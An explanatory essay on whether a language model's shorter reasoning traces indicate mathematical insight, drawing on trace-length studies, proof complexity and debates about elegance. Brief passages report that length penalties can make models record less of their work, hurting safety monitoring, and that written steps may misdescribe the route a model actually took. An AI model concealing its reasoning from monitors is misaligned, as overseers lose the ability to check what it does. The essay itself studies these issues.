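# Whether shorter reasoning traces reflect deeper insight: conciseness and correctness in language-model mathematics

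## Reasoning traces and the argument from brevity to insight

Language models that solve mathematics problems usually write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The length of the trace varies a good deal even for the same problem, and when one model makes several attempts, the shorter ones are often more accurate. One possible explanation is that in a short, correct attempt the model saw what makes the problem easy, while in a long one it tried possibilities until something worked. Whether the pattern supports this explanation depends on what trace length measures, and so on how models come to write traces.

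### Tokens, traces and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or single symbols. To write each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the question and everything it has written so far. A program then draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Trace length is the number of tokens in the trace. Token counts are safest to compare within a single model, because developers divide text into tokens differently. According to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 Token Usage*, the same input can come to 1.35 times as many tokens in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as in the previous version.

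Because the program draws each token at random, two attempts at the same problem soon diverge. One may begin by naming an unknown and another by trying small cases, and every later token depends on that start. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's paper on its reasoning model of that name, reports a temperature of 1 for most of the training and 0.6 for testing, where always taking the most probable token made long traces repeat themselves. The same network, with the same knowledge, produces both the short attempt and the long one. So if only the short attempt shows insight, the insight is a property of that attempt and not simply of the model.

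Before reasoning models existed, users had to ask a model to write out its steps, typically by telling it to think step by step. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary model given this instruction tends to follow one approach to its end without checking it. A reasoning model instead tries an approach, tests the result, goes back, tries another, and closes with a summary of the best solution it found. OpenAI's o1 was the first to show how well this could work, but OpenAI kept its traces private. DeepSeek made R1's traces public, along with the trained model.

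DeepSeek-R1 puts its reasoning trace between a pair of markers and its written solution after them. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a worked example that shows how much the two can differ. The problem is to find the whole number n for which a certain minimum is also a whole number. In the trace, the model arrives at √(n⁴ + 289), writes that this seems too simple, and rechecks its steps. It then works through the factor pairs of 289 and checks n = 12 by arithmetic. The written solution gives the derivation without the doubts.

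### How training made traces long

DeepSeek-AI's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning rather than from examples. In this kind of training, the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes the practical advantage that no person has to judge the outputs.

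For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 outputs. A rule gave each one a reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the trace between its markers. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each output with the other 15. If r is an output's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and 4 have the right answer. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The mean score is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct outputs and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

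The reward has no term for length, yet traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek-AI argues that a longer trace leaves room for checking and for alternative approaches, and that training reinforced these habits because they led to correct answers. The growth is not steady in every such training run. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which outputs first shrink and then lengthen.

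Many researchers read the growth in response length during training as a sign of better reasoning, which is the opposite of inferring insight from brevity. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of this growth may come from the training formula. GRPO, as they write it, divides an output's advantage by its number of tokens. A wrong output with an advantage of −0.58 therefore receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Among correct answers, the formula favours short ones, because the bonus is divided among fewer tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that people often take longer responses as evidence that a model is "learning to reason".

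A formula that pushes correct answers to be short and lets wrong ones grow can create a correlation between brevity and correctness, even if the shorter answers don't reflect deeper insight. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone how much of the correlation in any given model arises this way.

### The tests and the scores

Most research on trace length uses competition problems with a single answer that a program can check. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. It has two papers a year, each with 15 questions, for a total of 30, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to Vals AI, a company that tests models. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is a student-run contest at a similar or higher level. Its February 2026 test set has 33 problems because it leaves out questions that ask for a proof or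 a construction, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. MATH-500 has 500 problems from an older collection called MATH, sorted into five levels by how hard people find them. *Omni-MATH* (2024) has 4,428 olympiad-level problems from more than 30 areas of mathematics.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the evaluation platform MathArena, describes the easier final-answer competitions as saturated, meaning that frontier models get nearly everything right. The problems are still convenient for studying traces because a program can easily grade thousands of attempts. However, they have another weakness that is more relevant to insight. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) warn in *MathArena* that a model can reach a correct final answer by recognising a pattern or by brute-force enumeration, which the grading program cannot detect.

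Three scores recur. Accuracy, also called pass@1, is the share of attempts that are correct, averaged over problems. Majority voting takes many attempts at one problem and keeps the most common final answer. It can succeed where most attempts fail: if 6 attempts out of 16 give the right answer and the other 10 give ten different wrong ones, the right answer wins the vote. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

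pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

so a model that succeeds one time in four has a pass@4 of about 68%. Pass@k measures what a model can reach at all. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 in this way, to see whether an untrained model ever finds a correct answer for training to reinforce. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has put the gap between a model's accuracy and the share of problems it solves at least once down to a lack of reliability, not of capability.

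### Three lengths

"Shorter" can refer to the trace, the written solution, or the total search across every attempt or agent that worked on the problem. One of these can easily be short when another is long. For example, a problem might ask for all positive whole numbers n for which n² + 45 is a perfect square.

System A makes a single attempt. It tries small values, then remainders, abandons both, and finally finds that if n² + 45 = m², then (m − n)(m + n) = 45. The factor pairs 1 × 45, 3 × 15 and 5 × 9 give n = 22, 6 and 2. Its written solution contains only those last two lines. System B runs eight agents in parallel, each using a different approach. Seven fail. The eighth checks n = 1 to 22 in order, then finds that when n is greater than 22, consecutive squares differ by more than 45, so there are no more solutions. Its written solution is the list of 22 checks.

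| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace that led to the answer | 3,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Written solution | 60 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Total search, all traces | 3,000 tokens | 6,400 tokens |

Someone who sees only the successful trace will call B more economical, while someone who sees only the written solutions will call A more economical and find its solution more insightful, even though A needed a long search to find it.

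Arrangements like System B are in commercial use. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a main agent that gives parts of a task to subagents working in parallel, then combines their output. Outsiders often cannot see all three lengths. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced two new results on gaps between prime numbers. It published the proofs with an abridged version of the model's reasoning, so a reader can measure the length of the proofs but not of the search that produced them.

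### The argument in four premises

The inference from a short trace to insight, and from there to elegance, runs as follows.

1. On the same problem, a model's shorter traces are more often correct.
2. A shorter trace contains less search.
3. Less search shows that the model grasped the problem, and did not merely stop early, get lucky, recall the answer or do the work unseen.
4. A solution found with little search is an elegant one.

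Premise 1 is a statistical claim, and it has support. *Re²* (2026), for example, reports it from 128 responses to each problem. The words "on the same problem" are essential because hard problems lead to both longer traces and more errors, so a comparison across problems would make long traces look bad even if length did no harm. Comparing one model's attempts at one problem holds the difficulty fixed. The result is still a frequency, and it doesn't show how any particular short trace reached its answer.

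In premise 2, search means trying approaches or cases and moving on to others when those fail. A token count also includes text that isn't search, since a model may restate the question, explain a step twice, or recheck a result it has already verified. Two traces that contain the same search can therefore differ severalfold in length, and removing the repetition from the longer one would not change how it reaches the answer.

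Most of the difficulty is with premise 3. If the invented problem had 7 in place of 45, n = 3 would be the only solution. A model that tries 1, 2 and 3 and stops at the first success would then give the right answer in very few tokens, without ruling out larger values. Another attempt might open with the factorisation through chance in sampling, even though the model would start elsewhere nine times in ten. A third model might have seen the problem in its training data. Last, the network may do work that it doesn't write down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) uses the term latent shortcuts for routes inside the network, including memorised patterns, that produce an answer while the written steps describe a different method. All four would yield short, correct traces, and a token count cannot distinguish them from insight.

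Premise 4 infers what a solution is like from how the model found it, and a simple case casts doubt on that inference. Solving x² − 7x + 3 = 0 with the standard formula takes no search, yet few mathematicians would call the result elegant. System A's two lines could more reasonably be called elegant, and they came at the end of a long trace. The premise could therefore be false even if short traces were good evidence of insight.

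### Falling token counts as progress

Developers already make part of this argument publicly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) says that smarter models solve problems in fewer steps, with "less backtracking, less redundant exploration, less verbose reasoning". Its evidence comes from software engineering: at a medium setting, Opus 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a standard coding test with 76% fewer output tokens. OpenAI says it has aimed for each model generation since GPT-5 to do longer tasks with fewer tokens. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) plots models' scores against their output tokens per task. On its general index, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third of the tokens (27,000 against 78,000).

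Much of the interest in shorter reasoning traces is commercial. Customers pay by the token, so the price of a task depends on both the rate and how much the model writes. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical rates. A model that reaches the same answers in fewer tokens is cheaper and faster, whether or not its brevity reflects insight.

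Why a trace is short matters more once developers train for brevity directly, for example with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) is one of many papers on training models to reason concisely. If short traces come from insight, such training might encourage it. But the penalty depends only on the number of tokens, which a model can also reduce by giving up sooner or writing down less of its work. Writing down less makes safety monitoring harder, because people and monitoring programs read traces to check what a model is doing. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and partly attributed this to the model's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

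## What insight and elegance mean in mathematics

The argument from brevity depends on what insight and elegance mean. Insight here means recognising a feature of a problem that makes most of the search for a solution unnecessary. Elegance is a quality that mathematicians ascribe to solutions, though they disagree about what it consists of. A puzzle about dominoes shows insight clearly, because the amount of searching that the insight saves is large enough to measure.

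### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black published a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed, leaving 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares. Can 31 dominoes cover all the remaining squares?

One way to find out whether dominoes can cover a board missing two opposite corners is to try every arrangement. A systematic solver takes the first uncovered square, going left to right and top to bottom, and lays a domino on it pointing right or, if that fails, pointing down. When neither fits, the solver goes back to the last choice and changes it. On a 4 × 4 board with those corners missing, this procedure reaches 13 dead ends and then has nothing left to try, which proves that seven dominoes cannot cover the 14 squares. The number of ways to cover an intact board rises from 36 at 4 × 4 to 6,728 at 6 × 6 and 12,988,816 at 8 ×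 8. These figures don't count the dead ends on boards with missing corners, but they give an idea of how quickly the work grows.

The short solution uses the colours. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, say white, so the mutilated board has 32 black squares and 30 white ones. A domino covers one black square and one white square wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, which the board doesn't have. This argument rules out every arrangement without checking any of them, and it would be just as short for a board with a million squares.

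Shmuel Winograd found another proof, which doesn't use the colours. The top row has 7 squares. Horizontal dominoes cover them in pairs, so an odd number of vertical dominoes reach into the second row. That leaves an odd number of free squares there, so an odd number of vertical dominoes reach into the third row, and so on through all seven gaps between rows. The sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same reasoning by columns gives an odd number of horizontal ones. The total would then be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

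### What the missing idea costs

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a test for theorem-proving programs. A program receives it as a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, which don't include the squares' colours. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes the standard version, in which each variable represents whether one domino covers two particular adjacent squares, and each square must share a domino with exactly one neighbour. The 8 × 8 puzzle has 108 variables for the 62 remaining squares.

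Many such programs rely on a rule called resolution, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", since A is either true or false. A resolution proof applies this rule until it reaches a contradiction, and its length is the number of lines. In *A Tough Nut for Tree Resolution* (2000), Dantchev and Riis studied a restricted form in which a proof must derive a line again each time it uses it, much as a simple backtracking search repeats work in different branches. They proved that every such proof for a 2n × 2n mutilated board has at least 2^(cn) lines, for some positive constant c and large n. In *Planar tautologies hard for resolution* (2001), they proved the same kind of bound for general resolution, where a proof can reuse its lines, and so confirmed a conjecture McCarthy had made in 1964.

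The pigeonhole principle has the same difficulty. It says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes, which is obvious by counting. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of it must grow exponentially with n. The chessboard problem is a pigeonhole problem because each of the 32 black squares needs its own white partner, and there are only 30 white squares. In both cases, resolution cannot compactly express that one collection is larger than another. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution* (2026) proves an exponential bound for a stronger system, which can also reason about whether sums are odd or even, on a version of the principle that writes hole numbers in binary.

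These theorems describe how proofs grow in a particular language, so they don't give a proof length for the 8 × 8 board or show that the puzzle is hard for every method. Standard algorithms for pairing neighbouring squares can decide whether dominoes cover a board in time that grows only as a power of its size. Proofs can also be short if new definitions are allowed. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) gives compact proofs that scan the board column by column and keep a count modulo 3, which tracks only the remainder after division by 3. This count detects the surplus of two black squares because 2 is not a multiple of 3.

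The hard part is thinking of the definition. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere describe the well-known short argument as resting on an abstraction that is hard to discover with automated methods. Seeing that colour matters adds a concept to the problem that replaces an exponentially long list of cases. This is a strong example of insight because the saving has been proved, whereas for most problems nobody knows how much search an idea has saved.

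### What mathematicians have meant by elegance

The colouring argument is also a standard example of an elegant proof. In his 1940 essay *A Mathematician's Apology*, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy tried to explain the appeal of such proofs. His main examples were two Greek proofs. One is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The product of all the primes up to any point, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so it must have a prime factor that is not among them. The other is the proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2. Hardy found in both "a very high degree of unexpectedness, combined with inevitability and economy".

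Hardy called a proof economical if it needed only one line of attack and its tools were simple compared with the result. He considered the enumeration of cases one of the duller forms of argument. A long proof could still be economical, and Hardy said that the proofs of many harder theorems were, though only a trained reader could appreciate them. Economy in this sense depends less on the number of words than on the number of separate ideas and cases. The other two qualities Hardy named, unexpectedness and inevitability, don't concern the size of a proof.

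David Hilbert considered making the simplicity of proofs a subject of mathematics. His 1900 list of unsolved problems has 23 entries, and his notebooks describe a 24th that he left out. Thiele, who translated the entry in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*, dates it to about 1901. Hilbert wanted criteria of simplicity, or a proof that certain proofs are the simplest possible. He thought some proofs could be compared by breaking them into elementary operations and counting those. He also wrote that under given conditions there can be only one simplest proof. Where a theorem has two proofs, he wanted mathematicians to "chart the entire region which lies between them", as *Hilbert's problems, Kant, and decidability* translates the entry. They were to derive each proof from the other or find exactly which assumptions and aids each one uses.

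The phrase "under given conditions" matters because a claim about the simplest proof means little without specifying which tools are allowed. The chessboard theorem, for example, has no short proof in plain resolution but has a compact one once definitions are allowed. Even with the tools fixed, counting steps would show which proof is shortest but not which is most elegant. Thiele calls simplicity a highly subjective guide to the beauty of a proof.

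Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, spoke of a book in which God keeps the perfect proof of every theorem, and he praised a proof by saying that it came from the Book. He offered no criteria for such proofs, so mathematicians would have to recognise them on sight. Sa, a researcher at Loughborough University, counts Hardy and Erdős among the realists about mathematical beauty, who think that judgements of beauty can be correct or incorrect and so tend to expect experts to agree.

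### How mathematicians rate proofs

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested some of these ideas with a survey. They recruited 255 mathematicians through university departments: 146 PhD students, 23 postdocs and 86 faculty members. Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated, from 1 to 5, how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The adjectives included "striking", "dense", "useful" and "careless". They asked participants to judge the proof as written, not as someone might improve it.

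Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. It produced five groups. They set one aside because participants rarely thought its words, such as "crude" and "flimsy", were accurate for any proof. They named the other four groups aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" and "elegant" belonged to aesthetics. "Simple" belonged to intricacy, at the opposite end from "dense" and "difficult".

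The direct correlations support the same conclusion. A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings rank the proofs identically, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Pair of adjectives | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| beautiful, elegant | 0.75 |
| beautiful, enlightening | 0.57 |
| beautiful, efficient | 0.33 |
| elegant, simple | 0.15 |
| beautiful, minimal | 0.12 |
| beautiful, simple | 0.08 |

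The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet many mathematicians say that beauty and simplicity go together, and Michael Atiyah called elegance more or less synonymous with simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that mathematicians make this connection because simple proofs are easier to remember, and so come to mind when someone asks for examples of beautiful proofs.

The survey did not measure proof length, and a long proof can be simple. Its results therefore count more directly against "elegant means simple" than against "elegant means short", although the weak figure for "minimal" gives little support to the second claim. The participants were volunteers who each rated a different proof, so the survey shows how the words correlate but not whether two mathematicians would apply them to the same proof. For their follow-up, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and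 Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians about a single proof, taken from a collection inspired by Erdős's Book, and found widespread disagreement on all four dimensions. If experts disagree this much about a proof chosen for its beauty, whether a solution is called elegant depends partly on who reads it.

### A theorem with short and long proofs

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated that every prime one more than a multiple of 4 is a sum of two squares. For example, 13 is 4 + 9, and 29 is 25 + 4. Hardy ranked this among the finest theorems in arithmetic, but regretted that only a fairly expert mathematician could follow any proof of it. Inglis and Aberdein mention a survey from 1990 in which some mathematicians rated the theorem lower for lacking a simple proof. In February of that year, *A One-Sentence Proof* (Zagier, 1990) had given a proof that fits in a single sentence.

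The proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals the prime p. It uses two involutions, which are rules that lead back to the starting point when applied twice. An involution sorts the triples into pairs, except for any triples that it leaves unchanged. Zagier's first involution turns each triple into another by a rule that depends on the size of x:

| Size of x | New x | New y | New z |
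| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| less than y − z | x + 2z | z | y − x − z |
| between y − z and 2y | 2y − x | y | x − y + z |
| more than 2y | x − 2y | x − y + z | y |

The first involution leaves exactly one triple unchanged, so the number of triples is odd. The second involution swaps y and z. An odd number of triples cannot all form pairs, so this swap must also leave at least one unchanged. That triple has y = z, so p = x² + (2y)².

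For p = 29 there are five triples: (1, 1, 7), (1, 7, 1), (3, 1, 5), (3, 5, 1) and (5, 1, 1). The first rule leaves (1, 1, 7) unchanged, pairs (1, 7, 1) with (3, 1, 5), and pairs (3, 5, 1) with (5, 1, 1). The swap leaves (5, 1, 1) unchanged, which gives 29 = 5² + 2².

A reader can check all of this and still not know where the three-part rule came from. Elsholtz, in *A combinatorial approach to sums of two squares and related problems*, calls the proof quite mysterious, and Chan (2021), in *Windmills of the Minds*, reports that the rule has been called "black magic". By Hardy's standards the proof is unexpected and economical, but the choice of rule doesn't seem inevitable. The proof is also short partly because Zagier called several checks immediate and left them to the reader. Elsholtz points out that writing them out makes the proof a good deal longer.

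Zagier's rule is easier to understand with a picture. Each triple (x, y, z) can be drawn as a square of side x with four y-by-z rectangles attached around it like the sails of a windmill. The total area is x² + 4yz, which equals p. *Formal verification of Zagier's one-sentence proof* (2021) explains that each outline fits either one or two of these windmills. Zagier's rule exchanges the windmills when there are two, which have central squares of different sizes, and changes nothing when there is only one. For a prime of this kind, there is only one such unchanged windmill. Chan's explanation takes several pages and covers five cases. His proof-checking program had confirmed the algebra from the definition, but he still wanted to see the geometry. Zagier had noted that the one-sentence version gives no method of finding the squares, but Chan also proves that alternating the two rules from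 (1, 1, k), where p = 4k + 1, always leads to them. For 29, the path is (1, 1, 7), (1, 7, 1), (3, 1, 5), (3, 5, 1), (5, 1, 1).

Elsholtz shows how someone might have found the rule. Suppose the rule multiplies and adds x, y and z using whole-number coefficients that don't depend on the prime, turns solutions into solutions, and leaves only (1, 1, k) unchanged. These conditions determine the middle line of Zagier's rule, and the other two lines follow from keeping every number positive. This derivation is much longer than Zagier's one-sentence proof, but it shows why the rule has this form.

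The theorem also has a proof that is short because it cites a powerful result. *Sum of Two Squares*, a set of notes hosted at Stanford, uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i² = −1. For 29, the proof starts from 12² + 1 = 145 = 5 × 29. In the Gaussian integers, 29 therefore divides (12 + i)(12 − i), but it divides neither factor. A prime would have to divide one of them, so 29 is not prime there, and it factorises as (5 + 2i)(5 − 2i) = 5² + 2². The argument takes a few lines, but the notes point out that it assumes Gaussian integers factorise as ordinary whole numbers do, which needs its own proof. The argument is short and illuminating for a reader who already knows that result, but anyone else needs a long additional proof. Hilbert's demand to list the aids that a proof uses applies here, since the same text can be brief or incomplete depending on what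 the reader may take for granted.

Even people who collect elegant proofs don't always prefer the shortest. Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler compiled *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős. According to Elsholtz, the first edition used Zagier's proof about sums of two squares, and the second replaced it with the longer proof by Roger Heath-Brown that Zagier had condensed. A later version of the chapter, *Representing numbers as sums of two squares*, calls Heath-Brown's proof "clearly a Book Proof".

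### Short results that take long to find

Zagier's sentence contains almost none of the work that led to it. Heath-Brown found his proof in 1971 by simplifying part of a method that Joseph Liouville had developed over eighteen papers in the nineteenth century. Two ideas from the theory of computation help explain why a short result can take so much work.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program can do much better than to contain the whole record. K takes no account of how long the program runs. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a second measure, logical depth, that does. In one common form, the depth of x is the shortest running time of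 any program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one:

depth_s(x) = min { running time of q : q prints x and length of q ≤ K(x) + s }.

A string of zeros is shallow because its short program runs quickly. A record of coin tosses is shallow too, because its shortest program just copies it out. A deep string has a short program, but every program close to the shortest in length takes a long time to run. A table of the best move in every position of a complicated board game is probably deep, because the rules fit on a page but working out the table from them takes an enormous amount of computation.

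A proof can also be deep, meaning that it has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. Suppose a theorem takes t bits to state and its shortest proof has L bits. One program could contain the theorem and try every string, in order of length, until it finds a valid proof. This program is only a little longer than t bits, however long the proof is, but it may have to check about 2^L strings. Another program could contain the proof and print it immediately, but it needs about L bits. If L is much larger than t, the proof may be deep.

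Very short proofs are never deep in Bennett's sense, because a program that just prints one is already about as short as possible. They can still be hard to find. A proof of 25 characters, stored at 8 bits each, is one of 2^200 strings of that length, or about 1.6 × 10^60. In the worst case a solver searches these blindly, but a solver with some idea of where to look will skip nearly all of them. Readers can't tell from the length of the finished proof which kind of search produced it.

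Better search methods don't always remove the difficulty. In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller show that it is NP-hard to find a resolution proof at most polynomially longer than the shortest one. No algorithm can always do this efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Resolution is slow on the mutilated chessboard because every resolution proof is long, but the theorem shows that even when a short proof exists, finding it or one close to it in length may be impractical.

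After a long and painstaking effort to understand something, mathematicians may remember the key idea as a sudden flash, which the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota called the light-bulb mistake. Andrew Wiles did remember the effort behind his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In an account quoted by Inglis and Aberdein, he said that his breakthroughs sometimes took only a moment but came after "many months of stumbling around in the dark".

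### Testing for insight with variants

If length cannot identify insight, a better test is to change the problem. Someone who sees why the mutilated chessboard cannot be tiled with dominoes can also deal with boards of other sizes and other missing squares, whereas someone who memorised or guessed "impossible" can answer only the original question. Some of the variants should be possible to tile, since otherwise repeating "impossible" would always succeed.

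| Board | Squares of each colour left | Can dominoes cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 8, opposite corners missing | 32 and 30 | No |
| 8 × 8, two corners on the same side missing | 31 and 31 | Yes |
| 8 × 9, opposite corners missing | 35 and 35 | Yes |
| 8 × 8, any four squares of one colour missing | 32 and 28 | No |
| 8 × 8, both neighbours of a corner missing, and two squares of the corner's colour elsewhere | 30 and 30 | No |

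The familiar answer, that dominoes cannot cover the board, is wrong for the 8 × 9 board, because its opposite corners have different colours. With 8 rows and 9 columns, and the top-left and bottom-right corners missing, horizontal dominoes fill columns two to nine of the top seven rows. Three vertical dominoes fill rows two to seven of the first column, and four horizontal ones fill the rest of the bottom row.

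Variants can also separate two insights that solve the original equally well. Winograd's counting argument and the colouring argument both work for any two missing squares of the same colour on the 8 × 8 board. With four missing squares of one colour, the counting argument shows only that the number of dominoes must be even, which is no contradiction because the remaining 60 squares need 30 dominoes. The colouring argument still shows immediately that no tiling exists.

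The colouring has limits too. The last board in the table has equal numbers of each colour, but the corner has lost both its neighbours, so no domino can cover it. A solver who fails there may understand the colouring but have overlooked the isolated corner. Ralph Gomory proved that equal numbers of each colour are enough to guarantee a covering when only two squares are missing from the 8 × 8 board. His proof follows a closed path through all 64 squares. Removing one square of each colour cuts the path into pieces of even length, and dominoes can cover each piece end to end.

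The two-squares theorem is a harder test of the same kind. Elsholtz's derivation of Zagier's rule also works for some other equations. For example, it shows that every prime of the form 8k + 3 equals x² + 2y² for some whole numbers x and y (11 = 3² + 2·1²), and that every prime of the form 12k + 7 equals 3x² + 4y² (19 = 3·1² + 4·2²). It also shows where the method has difficulty, because for some equations the rule would need infinitely many cases. Someone who had only memorised Zagier's three lines would have no obvious way to find the new rules or predict which equations cause difficulty.

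A solver can succeed on variants without insight, by memorising them too or by using a general matching algorithm that ignores the colours. Larger boards help detect the algorithm, because it has far more to do on a 100 × 100 board than on an 8 × 8 one, while a solver who uses the colouring still only has to compare the colours of the two missing corners. The best evidence of insight is therefore correct answers to unfamiliar variants, including those where the answer changes, with work that hardly grows as the board does.

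## Length and correctness on the same problem

The first premise of the argument from brevity is that a model's shorter traces on a given problem are correct more often than its longer ones. Researchers test this by having a model attempt each problem many times and comparing the accuracy of the short and long attempts.

### Twenty attempts at each problem

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, compared short and long attempts at the same problem using four open models. These were R1-670B, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1; R1-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's traces; Alibaba's QwQ-32B; and Nvidia's LN-Super-49B. Each model made 20 attempts at every problem in a set drawn from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 HMMT, with 30 problems from each. They then scored each model on its shortest attempt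 at every problem, on its longest, and on a random one. They left out attempts that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing, because many of these were stuck in a loop.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three competitions, with the average trace length in tokens.

| Model | Shortest attempt | Random attempt | Longest attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
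| R1-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| R1-670B | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

All four models do best on their shortest attempts and worst on their longest. LN-Super-49B gets 57 of the 90 problems right with the shortest and 26 with the longest. For every model, though, taking the longest attempt lowers accuracy more than taking the shortest raises it. With QwQ-32B, the loss is 12.2 points and the gain is 2.2. The data are therefore stronger evidence that very long attempts tend to be wrong than that very short ones tend to be right.

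Some single competitions are exceptions. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B scores 66.7% with its shortest attempts and 72.3% with random ones. R1-32B does slightly worse with its shortest attempts on HMMT (36.7% against 38.3%), and so does R1-670B on AIME 2024 (83.3% against 83.8%). Each problem in a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points, so even the largest of these gaps amounts to fewer than two problems, which chance could easily produce. If a model solves ten of the 30 problems about half the time and always gets the same result on the other 20, its score with one attempt per problem has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

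The same caution applies to small gains. QwQ-32B's average advantage of 2.2 points is two problems out of 90. LN-Super-49B's advantage of 15.7 points is about 14 problems. That advantage and the losses from the longest attempts are much harder to attribute to chance. Two smaller models that Hassid and colleagues tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also did best with their shortest attempts in all three competitions.

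A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 200 proof problems, with another model judging the results. The updated DeepSeek-R1, which averages 83.8% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt per problem, produced fully correct proofs for 37% of the 200 problems. Some of the short traces with correct answers in the experiments on length may therefore contain mistakes that didn't affect the answer.

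### Separating length from difficulty

Hassid and colleagues also show how strongly difficulty affects trace length. They sorted each model's problems into thirds by how often the model solved them and averaged the length of its traces in each third. For R1-32B, in thousands of tokens:

| Third | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 4.9 | 13.7 |
| Medium | 10.9 | 17.3 |
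| Hard | 14.4 | 15.8 |

Correct traces are shorter than incorrect ones in every difficulty third. But correct traces on hard problems are about three times as long as correct traces on easy ones, and slightly longer than incorrect traces on easy ones. If all we know is that a trace has 14,000 tokens, it could be a correct solution to a hard problem or a failed attempt at an easy one.

Length also rises with difficulty when the model makes no mistakes. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one distilled from R1 and one called DeepScaler, on problems from MATH. On the problems that DeepScaler solved in all ten attempts, its traces averaged 1,691 tokens when the other model was also right every time and 2,833 when the other model sometimes failed.

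This is why correlations that pool attempts at different problems exaggerate the effect. For example, a model might attempt two problems equally often, always using 5,000 tokens on the first, which it solves 90% of the time, and 15,000 on the second, which it solves 20% of the time. Length is unrelated to success within either problem, but across all attempts the correct traces average about 6,800 tokens and the incorrect ones about 13,900. Su and colleagues report a correlation of −0.72 between length and accuracy for the R1 distillation on MATH, where incorrect responses averaged 6,521 tokens and correct ones 2,907. An unknown part of that correlation comes from differences between the problems.

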